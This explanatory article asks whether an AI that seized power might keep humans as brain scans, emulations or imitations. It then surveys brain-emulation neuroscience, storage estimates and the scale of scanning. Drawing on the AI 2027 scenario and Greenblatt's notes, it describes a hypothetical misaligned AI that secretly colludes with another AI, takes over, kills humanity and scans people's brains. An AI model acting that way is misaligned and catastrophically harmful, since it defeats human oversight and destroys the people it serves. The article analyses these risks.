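# Preserving humans as stored information or simulations instead of living people

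## What would it mean to store humans instead of keeping them alive?

Some people who write about advanced AI have described an outcome between human survival and extinction. An AI system takes control of the world and all living humans die, but the AI keeps data about them. The data might be detailed brain scans, or only genomes and writings. The AI might store the data forever, or use it to run simulated people the next day or a million years later. Whether anyone would survive this depends partly on neuroscience and computing, partly on the AI's goals, and partly on what makes someone the same person over time, a question philosophers debated long before computers existed.

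A concrete version appears in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. It follows a fictional American company whose AI systems become far more capable than any human while their goals drift away from the company's. In the "race" ending, one of two, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using a system that the company's own safety researchers distrust. That system designs a successor loyal to itself, the successor makes a secret deal with its Chinese counterpart, and by 2030 a joint AI controls a robot economy that has run out of room to grow. The AI kills all humans to make room, hunting down the few who survive its first attack. Robots then scan the victims' brains and place copies in memory "for future study or revival".

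The story ends a few years later with no humans revived. A memory bank holds the genomes of all animals and plants, including humans, along with brain scans "when appropriate". The AI also keeps some human-like creatures, which it has engineered to suit itself. They are to humans what corgis are to wolves, and they spend their days in office-like rooms approving of whatever they see on their screens.

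A footnote to the sentence about scanning reads: "Arguably this means only a few people actually died. Arguably." The few are presumably those whose brains the robots never scanned. The footnote gives no argument, and the repeated "arguably" suggests that the authors know how much they are leaving open. If a brain scan is only a detailed record of a person and not a continuation of their life, everyone died.

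Kokotajlo and his co-authors say they aimed for predictive accuracy, and they drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They call the result one of many possible futures. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The scans come at the end of the forecast, where the writers say they are guessing at the strategy of something much cleverer than themselves, like predicting the moves of a far better chess player, so it would be a mistake to read much into the detail.

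### Records, emulations and imitations

A misaligned AI is an AI whose goals differ from what its developers intended. An AI takeover is an event in which misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over the world, against human wishes. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written for the AI safety research group Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt defines takeover more narrowly. He excludes cases where AIs acquire their power through deals with humans that they largely honour, and worlds where digital successors of humanity, such as emulated minds, hold an appreciable share of the power. Any simulated people in a takeover, in this sense, therefore exist at the AIs' discretion.

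A brain record is stored data about one person's brain, meant to be detailed enough to rebuild that person's mind. An emulation is a computer model, built from such a record, that reproduces how that brain works while the model runs. Running a record means executing an emulation built from it. Until someone runs it, the record has no thoughts and feels no passage of time, whether or not a running emulation would. People use the popular word "upload" for the scanning and the running together, so it doesn't distinguish a stored record from a running emulation.

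"Simulation of a human" is a broader term, covering any running model of a person from a loose imitation to a full emulation. Neuroscientists sometimes use the word more narrowly. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a survey of the field, reserve "simulation" for a model that matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing what goes on inside. An emulation, in their usage, matches the outputs because it implements the same internal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their minimum standard for a brain emulation has five parts. The model must:

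- cover approximately all the neurons;
- follow an accurate map of the synapses that join them (a connectome);
- represent the different types of cell;
- treat each neuron as at least a simple computing unit;
- work at the speed at which neurons fire.

For the human brain nobody is close to this.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), the longer text of the survey, illustrates the difference with a diary. Suppose a programmer builds a model of someone from her diary and asks it about a childhood event that she never wrote down. The model will most likely produce a plausible but invented answer. An emulation of her brain would find the actual memory trace, or report that there was none. A diary holds far less information than it would take to specify her brain, but the invented answer might well satisfy her friends and so hide how much is missing.

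### From an intact Earth to nothing at all

An AI that had taken over would have more than two options. The table lists them in order, from the one that leaves most of human life in place to the one that leaves none of it.

| Outcome | What still exists | Is anyone there to experience it? |
|---|---|---|
| Earth left intact | Living people in roughly their present surroundings, without power over the future | Yes |
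| People moved to a shelter | Living people in an enclosed habitat, on Earth or in space | Yes |
| People running as emulations | Active models of particular brains, and no human bodies | Only if a running emulation is conscious |
| Brain records kept but not run | Data, or preserved brains that nobody has scanned yet | No, though someone could run the records later |
| Only genomes, texts and behavioural traces kept | Information about the species, and about what individuals wrote, said and did | No, and the traces would support only imitations |
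| Nothing kept | No trace that anyone could use | No |

Greenblatt's notes cover the upper half of this range. He points out that an AI with only a very slight preference for keeping humans alive might still boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while housing people in a shelter, or might scan their brains and keep them as uploads. He expects each step down to take fewer resources, though even preserving the whole Earth would probably take less than a billionth of what the AI could eventually reach.

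In the essay *Message to Any Future AI*, Alexey Turchin (2021) gives more attention to the lower half. He compares the burden of keeping the Earth, keeping people in a space habitat, and keeping only information about them. Near the end, he makes a fallback request that if the AI must kill humanity, it should do so reversibly. It would freeze people's brains, or at least scan them, store the information almost forever, and rebuild the people when circumstances change. He also asks the AI to wait as long as possible, because it may later discover uses for humans that it cannot foresee.

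Turchin's request depends on the fact that an AI can move down the table at any time, but can move up only as far as the data it kept allows. To move down, it can scan people who live in a shelter, switch off emulations, or delete records. From a good brain record it could build an emulation, and conceivably a new body. From a genome it could at best produce a new human being with the same DNA and none of the memories, about as close to the original as an identical twin raised apart.

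Different people could also end up in different rows. Those alive at the takeover might leave brain records, while almost everyone who died earlier has left traces at most, since very few people have had their brains preserved. The statement "the AI might not wipe us out completely" is consistent with most rows of the table, so two people could agree with it while one pictures people living fairly ordinary lives under supervision and the other pictures a hard drive.

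### Six conditions for living again

Take someone who dies in the course of a takeover. For that person to live again as an emulation, six things have to be true:

1. The AI makes a record of the person's brain.
2. The record holds enough detail to rebuild the person's mind.
3. The record lasts until someone has a use for it.
4. The AI, or whoever obtains the record from it, runs it.
5. The running emulation is conscious.
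6. The conscious mind is the same person as the one who died.

Making a good record of a person and keeping it intact are engineering problems, while whether anyone later runs it depends on people's motives. Questions of consciousness and identity are harder to classify. No experiment now available would show whether the running copy is conscious or whether it continues the original person's mind, and philosophers who agree on all the physical facts still disagree about the second question.

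One failure breaks the chain. If *p*₁ is the probability that the AI makes a record, and each later *p* is the probability that the next condition holds given that all the earlier ones do, the chance that the person lives again is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅ × *p*₆.

The product of the six probabilities falls quickly. The numbers here are made up to illustrate this. If each probability is 0.9, *P* is about 0.53, so someone who is confident about every step should still regard the result as close to a coin toss. If each is 0.8, *P* is about 0.26, and if each is 0.5, it is under 0.02. With mixed values, such as 0.5 for making the record, 0.6 for its detail, 0.9 for its lasting, 0.3 for anyone running it, 0.7 for consciousness and 0.5 for identity, *P* is a little under 0.03.

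This sort of calculation can make nearly anything look improbable if it uses enough stages and sets the probability of each slightly too low. The usual mistake is to treat the stages as independent, which they probably aren't here. An AI that wanted these particular people back would scan them carefully, keep spare copies and eventually run them, whereas an AI that didn't want them back might do none of this.

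In another invented example, the AI is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful AI meets each of the four practical conditions (making, detail, lasting, running) with probability 0.9, and a careless one with probability 0.1. The probability that all four are met is ½ × 0.9⁴ + ½ × 0.1⁴, or about 0.33, and nearly all of it comes from the case where the AI is careful. Each condition has a probability of 0.5 on its own, and multiplying the four as if they were independent would give about 0.06, less than a fifth of the correct figure. Most of the practical uncertainty in this example is about which kind of AI took over.

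The correlation could also run the other way. An AI might want something human-like around and be content with a crude version, so it would be eager to run simulations but care little about whom they resemble. One commenter on the Redwood Research notes thought this was much more likely than the alternative if any human-related goal survived in the AI, and pictured crude simulated humans who praise its work around the clock. The office creatures in *AI 2027* are a biological version of the same idea.

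Unlike the practical conditions, the questions of consciousness and identity probably have the same answer for everyone. If one running emulation is not conscious, probably none are, and if a copied mind is never the original person, nobody comes back, however good the scans. A 3% figure is therefore closer to a small chance that a great many people wake up, and a large chance that nobody does, than to three people in every hundred waking up.

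Which of the six conditions matter depends on one's concern. Someone who hopes to live again needs all six. The last doesn't matter to a person who fears that an AI will create suffering minds, since a conscious copy can suffer whether or not it is the person whose brain the AI scanned. The copy can also be less detailed. An AI that wanted only to study human beings might need only a good record that lasts.

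### Who has taken the idea seriously

Several well-known writers on AI risk have discussed the idea, though mostly in passing. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote a short post called *But why would the AI kill us?* to explain why an AI indifferent to humanity would destroy it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that sparing humans would take so few resources that even a faint preference for doing so could be enough. Soares agreed that an AI might plausibly save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens. He also listed other possible outcomes, including a small future on an asteroid turned into a computer, an alien zoo, distant simulations and oblivion. He said he had not tried hard to work out which was most likely, because losing the rest of the universe mattered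 so much more to him. He thought every plausible continuation of humanity involved something he would "count pretty squarely" as death. His view differs greatly from the one in the *AI 2027* footnote, though both imagine much the same events.

None of this is research in the ordinary sense. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. Turchin's essay is part argument and part plea, and he estimates a roughly 1% chance that such a message would make an unsafe AI safer. *AI 2027* is the most carefully prepared of these texts, but it discusses the stored humans in only two sentences and a footnote.

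Evidence on the practical conditions has to come from people working on other things, mainly neuroscientists who map and model brains to understand them. There are also few of these researchers. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

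## What would have to be recorded to capture a person?

A brain record has to include whatever makes one person's memories and character different from another's. Most neuroscientists look for this in the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to the next. Learning strengthens some synapses, weakens others and creates new ones, so the same smell can trigger different activity in different people's brains.

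Experience changes other parts of the brain besides synapses. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) lists several places where a memory might leave a lasting mark, including molecules inside the cell that can be chemically changed, the ion channels that affect how readily a neuron fires, the insulation around its long fibres, and the mesh of molecules that surrounds it. These could work together. They could also hold copies of the same information, in which case a record that missed one of them might lose little.

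Since 2012 experimenters have been able to label neurons involved in a particular memory and later trigger its recall by switching those neurons on with light. Others have erased memories and created artificial ones. These experiments show which cells take part in a memory, but not which property of the cells stores it. Nobody has found an equivalent for memory of the genetic code, in which three DNA letters specify one building block of a protein.

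### Why a silent brain can keep its memories

A scan of a dead brain would miss all long-term memories if they existed only as ongoing electrical activity, but surgery provides good evidence that they don't. In deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, surgeons cool a patient and stop the circulation, and the brain's electrical activity ceases for a time. According to the review *Structural brain preservation*, this has no major effect on long-term memory or personality. The same is true of some avalanche survivors whose hearts had stopped from the cold. Very deep anaesthesia can also silence the cortex, and patients still wake up as themselves.

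Experiments with drugs that block protein production support the same conclusion. These drugs disrupt a new memory if an animal receives them during training or shortly afterwards, but they have no effect on recall if given six or more days later. By then the memory apparently depends on something stable. Short-term memory probably depends on temporary states of the cells, so someone whose brain was scanned at death would presumably lose their memory of at least the last few minutes.

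Researchers trained *C. elegans*, a tiny worm, then froze and revived it, and it still showed the learned behaviour. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* cites this as proof of principle, but adds that one of its authors ran the study and that nobody has independently replicated it.

When some neurons are cooled, their dendritic spines, the small protrusions where many synapses sit, disappear, then grow back in the same places on rewarming. People keep their memories through deep cooling, so at least part of the information may be stored in something other than the spines. A scan that recorded only spines could miss it.

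### How fine does the detail have to be?

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes eleven levels of detail for modeling a brain. From level 4 on, each level includes everything in the previous one and adds finer detail.

| Level | What the model contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | High-level information processing, as in early AI | The brain's actual parts |
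| 2. Brain region connectivity | Regions, and the links between them that all humans share | Individual wiring |
| 3. Network population | Neurons or groups of neurons, with their average activity | The timing of single nerve impulses |
| 4. Spiking network | Each neuron's firing, and the changing state of its synapses | Ion channels, and voltages within the cell |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
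| 6. Metabolome | Those concentrations | Amounts of each protein, and which genes are active |
| 7. Proteome | Proteins and gene activity | How proteins fit together into complexes |
| 8. Protein complexes | The states of the complexes | Where in the cell they are |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Their locations, and the cell's internal geometry | The random behaviour of single molecules |
| 10. Single molecules | The position of every molecule | Quantum interactions |
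| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | Nothing known |

Emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that a model can ignore everything below some level of detail and still predict what the system will do. Computers have this property. A programmer can predict what a computer will do from its bits, without tracking the electrons, because small differences in current don't change the result. Turbulent water lacks it, because small eddies alter large ones. If the brain lacks it too, emulation is infeasible.

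An informal poll at the workshop put the necessary level at 4 to 6. Two participants thought a coarser model might do, and two suspected that some elements from levels 8 or 9 would be needed, at least at first. The neuroscientist John Fiala thought capturing what is specific to an individual brain would take at least level 4, while others said level 5. The consensus was that scanning would need a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres across.

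Sandberg and Bostrom also distinguish an emulation that behaves like a human being in general from one that behaves like a particular person. Only the second needs to retain most of one person's memories and skills. An AI preserving only examples of the species could use the first kind, which would require far fewer brains.

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part in the workshop, later said in an interview with MIRI, *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), that the resulting document dealt almost exclusively with scanning the brain's structure. He said it neglected system identification, the problem of working out what an unknown component does. A scan might show the size and shape of a synapse without showing how it responds to a signal.

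The record can be less detailed than the model, though. If every neuron of a certain type has the same mix of ion channels, an AI could study that type once and store the results in a shared library. Each person's record would then only need to identify which neurons are of that type. The record needs to include only what differs between people and can't be inferred from other data.

### What neuroscientists expect

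In late 2024 Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists about this. They found 33 through a list of researchers on the physical basis of memory and 279 through the abstracts of a computational neuroscience conference. Only 12% of the first group contacted and 7% of the second replied, so the sample may not be typical, although the invitation didn't reveal the specific questions. One of the three authors works at the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in the answer.

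The respondents had to imagine that aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which fixes a brain with chemicals and then stores it in the cold, had worked perfectly on a laboratory animal. They then estimated the probability that the brain would retain enough information to decode, in theory, at least some long-term memories. The median estimate was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so the median reflects a divided field more than a shared estimate. Memory specialists gave a lower median than the others, 30% against 50%, though the difference could be due to chance.

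Decoding some memories is easier than rebuilding a mind, so the survey also asked how likely it was that an emulation could reproduce the animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median estimate was 40% if the builders had the structure of that animal's brain and recordings of activity from other members of its species, and 62% if they also had recordings from the animal's own cells.

That gap could matter a lot to people caught up in a takeover. The robots in *AI 2027* scan their victims after killing them, which corresponds at best to the 40% case, and brains start to deteriorate once blood stops flowing. An AI that wanted high-quality records would take measurements while people were still alive.

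Respondents agreed more about where memory is located, with 70.5% accepting that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular details. Most also thought that reading a memory would, in at least some instances, require measuring the types and locations of individual molecules. The two views are compatible because a synapse's strength depends partly on its receptor molecules, which a map of the connections between neurons doesn't include.

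### Reading a memory and running a worm

A more direct test would be to read something an animal had learned, such as its route through a maze, from its preserved brain. The Aspirational Neuroscience Prize exists to encourage this. In describing the prize, the Brain Preservation Foundation (2019) said the evidence that connections and spine sizes are enough was compelling but "nowhere near sufficient" to prove it.

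The $100,000 grand prize is for the first decoding of a non-trivial memory from a static map of synapses alone. It was still unclaimed in December 2025, according to *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), the newsletter of the Carboncopies Foundation, a charity that helps run the competition. The organisers had just given four papers $25,000 each for progress towards it, and hoped for a winner within a few years. Their expert panel was still discussing what "non-trivial" should mean.

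An emulation with the right parts and connections would remember things when it ran, even if its builders didn't know how to decode its memories. For this reason, *C. elegans* is arguably the better test. It has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. Nearly forty years later, the Carboncopies Foundation wrote that there was still no validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons.

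Part of the reason is that the electron microscope shows the shapes of cells and where they touch, but little about their molecules. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* lists neurotransmitters, receptor types and ion channels among the missing information. A modeller may know that neuron A contacts neuron B without knowing how strongly A affects B, or even whether A excites or inhibits B. Most models also omit the chemicals that alter the activity of whole groups of neurons. Worm models based on the wiring diagram reproduce specific behaviours, but nobody has shown that any of them works like the whole animal. The median respondent to the neuroscientists' survey expected an emulated worm around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125. Those are guesses about research by humans, and an AI able to take over the world might be much quicker.

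Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the fruit fly brain from its connectome, using very simple simulated neurons, and it correctly predicted some of the neural activity and behaviour involved in feeding. Feeding is an instinct that all flies share, so this doesn't show that the connectome contains what one fly has learned. But it suggests that wiring combined with general knowledge of neurons can predict more than the history of worm research implies.

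Present-day modellers cannot simulate the worm from its wiring diagram alone. A better-informed AI might be able to if the diagram lacks only general facts about worm neurons, since experiments on living worms could supply those facts and the AI could then apply them to old scans. But no later discovery could recover differences between individual worms that the scans did not record.

### How many bytes is a person?

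The largest detailed sample of human brain so far, which Shapson-Coe and colleagues published in 2024, gives a starting point. It is a cubic millimetre of cortex, and Nowinski, in *From the synaptome to the connectome*, a 2025 conference paper, puts its images at 1.4 petabytes. A petabyte is a million gigabytes. An adult brain has a volume of roughly 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so at the same resolution a whole brain would take

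1.2 × 10⁶ × 1.4 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.7 × 10²¹ bytes,

or 1.7 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a million petabytes). Other methods give similar figures. The resolution agreed at the 2007 workshop, with one byte for each point in the image, works out at about 1 zettabyte, and Nowinski gives 5.6 zettabytes for a complete image at 10 nanometres.

Most of this image data is redundant. The cubic millimetre contains about 150 million synapses, so its images use about 9 million bytes per synapse. An earlier paper, *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024), calculates that far fewer are needed to describe one. Five bytes are enough to identify one neuron among 86 billion, and two more identify one of its terminals. Recording only which neurons a synapse joins takes 9 to 14 bytes. Adding the synapse's position and size brings the total to between 25 and 46 bytes.

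A human brain has an estimated 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, roughly. At ten bytes per synapse, a list of the connections would take up 1 to 10 petabytes, at least a hundred thousand times less than the raw images. Nowinski estimates 0.39 to 59 petabytes for a brain of 86 billion neurons, depending on how many synapses each neuron has and how much detail the list includes.

The 2025 paper adds the branching shapes of the neurons and arrives at much larger totals, from 8.51 to 1,569 petabytes, but these contain an arithmetic error. Each synapse belongs to two neurons, so a hundred billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each have 50 trillion synapses in total. The paper gives 500 billion, then counts the synapses as 0.5 petabytes in the sum instead of 0.05. Correcting this gives a range of about 2.3 to 219 petabytes.

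These figures exclude molecular detail, which Nowinski expects to take substantially more space. As a rough illustration, a thousand one-byte measurements at every synapse would add 100 to 1,000 petabytes, still less than a thousandth of the size of the raw images. But making the compact version requires knowing which details matter. An AI that was unsure would have to keep the images, or keep the preserved brain and scan it later.

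### Genomes, interviews and old messages

A genome is far too small to list a person's synapses. The two copies in a human cell have about six billion letters in total, which fit into 1.5 gigabytes at two bits per letter. The genome guides how the brain grows, but it doesn't contain what the brain learns.

What people say and do reveals more about them as individuals. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested how well a language model could simulate people from interviews. They recruited 1,052 Americans, selected to reflect the population. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions, producing transcripts that averaged 6,491 words. To simulate each person, the researchers gave a language model the whole transcript and told it to answer as that person would. The participants and their simulations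 took the same surveys, games and experiments, and the participants repeated them two weeks later to show how consistent their own answers were.

On the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, the simulations gave the same answer as the real person 69% of the time. The participants matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time. Dividing 69 by 81 gives the paper's best-known result, that the simulations were 85% as accurate as the people themselves. Simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and politics scored 71% on the same measure, so the 85% can't be read as the share of a person that an interview captures. The two-hour interview added 14 points.

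Park and colleagues have since revised the study using Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. Its raw accuracy was 60.4% from demographics, 69.4% from interviews and 72.8% from interviews and survey answers combined, while people matched their own answers 79.5% of the time. Accuracy from interviews hardly changed between the two versions of the study, which suggests that it is limited more by what the transcripts contain than by the model's ability, though the comparison is rough because the scoring differs.

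The simulations did worst on economic games, in which the human participants divided or risked real money. Adding interviews and surveys did not improve the results, and no simulation that worked from a prompt did better than always guessing the average choice. People's accounts of themselves may be a poor guide to how they behave when something is at stake.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a tougher test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They gave each simulation one person's answers to more than 500 questions, then tested it on 19 new studies, on subjects from politics to luxury goods. These simulations scored 0.748 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Simulations given only demographic information scored 0.746, those given no personal information 0.734, and random answers 0.629. The correlation between the simulations' answers and those of the real people averaged 0.20, so the simulations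 were poor at predicting how people would differ from one another.

Park and colleagues checked for the same fault in their revised study. Their best-informed simulations agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time, so they captured something specific to the individual. It probably helped that most of the questions were standard survey items.

Imitating someone's conversation may be easier than predicting their choices. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a chatbot from ten years of one man's messages and had his friends and colleagues talk to it. In ten rounds the chatbot competed with a friend impersonating him, and the judges picked the chatbot in seven. When it competed with the man himself, the judges picked him in 13 of 20 rounds. With so few rounds, both results are consistent with guessing. The chats lasted at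 most ten minutes and dealt with set topics, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. The rules discouraged personal questions, so the game tested how well the chatbot copied the man's manner much more than whether it could reproduce his memories.

Longer histories expose other weaknesses. *CloneMem* (2026) tested imitations on diary-like records covering years of a life. The imitations often fell back on stock storylines and confused things a person had only tried with things they had committed to. The test used ten artificial lives, which are presumably less messy than real ones.

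A better model could fix some of this. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) sets the limit on a model's accuracy at the person's own consistency, since nobody answers exactly the same way twice. But a model could reach that limit on every survey and still have to invent any memory the person never mentioned, as the model built from a diary did. Wellyanto and colleagues describe another recent experiment in which imitations of a man failed with his acquaintances but did far better with strangers, and after a takeover there might be no acquaintances left to judge an imitation.

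## Could the brains of a whole population be scanned?

Nobody has yet mapped a whole mammal brain down to its synapses. The largest brain with a complete map is a fruit fly's, and a human brain has about 30 million times its volume. Some of the obstacles to mapping larger brains are shortages of money, machines and skilled people, which an AI in control of the world's industry could overcome. Others come from physics or from how quickly a brain decays.

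### From a brain to a wiring diagram

Mapping starts with fixation. As researchers kill the animal, they pump chemicals through its blood vessels to lock the brain's structure in place. They then remove the brain and prepare it for a microscope.

To prepare brain tissue for an electron microscope, researchers stain it with a heavy metal such as osmium, which makes cell membranes visible, and cut it into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick. Some laboratories use a beam of ions to shave layers as thin as 5 nanometres off a block and image each new surface. The fastest machines split their electron beam into 91 smaller ones that scan side by side.

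Ordinary light microscopes are cheaper, but they can't distinguish details much smaller than 250 nanometres, about five times the width of the thinnest nerve fibres. Expansion microscopy overcomes this limit by embedding a slice of brain tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls everything apart evenly, to about 24 times its original width in one version. Researchers can also attach fluorescent labels to particular proteins, which supplies some of the molecular information that electron microscopes miss. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes a recent demonstration, called LICONN, in which researchers traced neurons in mouse tissue this way with a fairly inexpensive microscope. Imaging a thousandth of a cubic millimetre took 6.5 hours.

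Software then aligns the images, follows each neuron from one to the next and marks the synapses. It has to be extremely reliable, because a nerve fibre one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images if they are 20 nanometres apart. With a 1 in 100,000 chance of a mistake at each image, the software would still lose the fibre about 40% of the time. Human proofreaders look for splits, where the software has broken one neuron into pieces, and merges, where it has joined two neurons together.

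All of these methods destroy the brain as a living organ. X-rays can image thicker pieces of tissue and leave them usable for other microscopes, but the brain still has to come out of the skull. The international SYNAPSE project plans to image a whole human brain with X-rays in slabs 2 to 3 millimetres thick. Its target resolution of 300 nanometres is enough to show cells and long-distance fibres, but not individual synapses.

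### Why a scan of a living person is not enough

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can scan a whole living brain, but only in large blocks. Functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, typically uses blocks a few millimetres across. The best experimental scanner uses blocks less than half a millimetre across. A cube half a millimetre wide has more than 100 trillion times the volume of the 10-nanometre cubes typically used to map synapses. Its signal combines the activity of hundreds or thousands of neurons. The signal also takes about ten seconds to rise and fall, while a nerve impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second.

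Implants can detect single impulses, but only from neurons close to an electrode. Surgeons using one of the densest probes have recorded about 100 human neurons at once, typically for 10 to 20 minutes. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, while the human brain has 86 billion neurons. Implanting enough of these devices to cover the whole brain would damage much of its tissue.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* concludes that recording every neuron in a living human brain is permanently out of reach. That may be too strong, especially if a superhuman AI develops the technology, but the obstacles go beyond poor instruments. Tissue scatters light, X-rays intense enough to show fine detail damage what they pass through, and wires take up space. Microscopic robots might get around these problems, though nobody has built any. Every method now foreseeable for recording a brain in detail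 requires the person to die.

### What has been mapped, and at what price

| Animal | Neurons | Volume (mm³) | Mapped in synaptic detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* worm | About 300 | 0.002 (whole body) | About ten individuals |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | 0.04 | A female brain, and a male brain with its nerve cord |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | 0.08 | Several whole brains imaged, with proofreading unfinished in 2025 |
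| Mouse | About 70 million | 420–460 | One cubic millimetre, with about 2% of its neurons fully proofread |
| Human | About 86 billion | 1–1.5 million | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons proofread at its release |

The map of the male fly is the most recently published of these. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026) calls it the largest brain map to date. It covers about 166,000 neurons, including those in the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. According to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026), Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for an earlier map of a fly's brain. At the same rate, a human brain would need roughly 600 trillion.

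The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 in today's money for the original worm map, finished in 1986, to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At that price, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion, and these are probably underestimates because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Zanichelli and colleagues plot the trend against two budgets, $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human. Those budgets would be enough once the price fell to about $14 per neuron for the mouse and $1.16 for the human. The researchers project about $1 by 2030, which would be a hundredfold fall in a few years, whereas the previous fall of that size took nearly four decades.

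Whether a whole population's brains could be scanned depends largely on proofreading. *Catena* (2026), a paper on brain-mapping software, notes that mapping the larval fruit fly's 3,016 neurons took nearly a decade of manual work. Reviewers of the human sample spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons in one human brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year of work for about 150 million people.

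AI already does some of this work. *Autoproof* (2025) used earlier human corrections to train a model that joined broken pieces of neurons in the male fly, saving the equivalent of four years of one person's work, compared with the estimated 50 to 100 years that such reconstructions have needed. *Probe-EM* (2026), another tracing system, cut manual proofreading time by a third. PATHFINDER builds many possible versions of a neuron and picks the most plausible shape. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, it made proofreading 84 times faster on high-quality images, but this result still has to be confirmed on other data.

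General-purpose AI models don't yet proofread well without training for the task. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed models small pieces of brain images and asked, for example, whether two coloured fragments belonged to the same neuron. Most open models did no better than chance. Claude Opus 5 scored 73% on this task in mouse tissue, compared with 50% for guessing. After training on a few thousand labelled examples, open models roughly matched specialist networks. They also worked on human tissue, although they had been trained only on mouse and fly tissue. The best of them detected wrongly merged human neurons with 77% accuracy, compared with 67% for the best specialist network. This is too low to leave a model unsupervised, but it took only a small amount of training on mid-sized models, and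 I would not expect proofreading to delay an AI capable of taking over the world.

### A map is not a working model

An emulation also needs rules for how each neuron responds to signals and how its connections change with learning. Researchers have made less progress on this than on mapping. They have never recorded every neuron in an animal's brain at once. The closest they have come is about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's neurons. In mice, they can record about a million neurons, just over 1% of the brain, roughly once per second.

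Even in the worm, signals often don't follow the paths that the wiring diagram predicts. Randi and colleagues found this by stimulating neurons one at a time and recording how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The mismatch arises partly because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance from synapses. Learning is even harder to study because the microscopes that show synapses best need dead tissue, so researchers can't use them to follow changes in the same synapse from day to day. An emulation with the wrong learning rules might behave normally for a few minutes but be unable to remember them afterward.

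The most publicised recent attempt at brain emulation is of a fruit fly. In March 2026, Eon Systems connected a model of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses to a simulated fly body, which then performed several behaviours, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The model is about the size of the fly's brain without the nerve cord, so something else presumably had to turn its output into leg movements. The demonstration also doesn't show that the model kept anything an individual fly had learned. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, though nobody yet has a mouse connectome to build it from. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* discloses that Philip Shiu, who co-wrote it and led earlier work on modelling the fly brain, owns shares in Eon.

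Size alone is less of a barrier. Lu and colleagues have simulated a network with as many neurons as a human brain on about 14,000 graphics processors, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. They based its connections on brain scans too coarse to show individual neurons, so the network has roughly the layout of a human brain but doesn't contain any person's memories. The Allen Institute in Seattle said in May 2026 that full emulations of a zebrafish and a fruit fly could arrive in three to eight years, and a human one probably in a few decades.

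An AI recording a whole population would need to work out only once how human neurons compute, apart from some adjustment for genetic differences, but it would have to scan every person's brain.

### Eight billion brains

Microscopists measure their work in voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. At 10 nanometres per side, a human brain contains about 1.2 × 10²¹ of them. For 8 billion people the total is

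8 × 10⁹ × 1.2 × 10²¹ ≈ 10³¹ voxels.

Scanning the whole population in one year would require imaging about 3 × 10²³ voxels, or 250 brains, per second. Doing it in a century would require about 3 × 10²¹ voxels, or 2.5 brains, per second. The best electron microscopes average 100 to 200 million voxels per second, including time lost to stoppages and sample changes. The table uses the higher figure.

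| People scanned | Time on one microscope | Microscopes needed to finish in a century | Microscopes needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190,000 years | 1,900 | 190,000 |
| 1,000 | 190 million years | 1.9 million | 190 million |
| 10,000 | 1.9 billion years | 19 million | 1.9 billion |
| 8 billion | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ years | 15 trillion | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |

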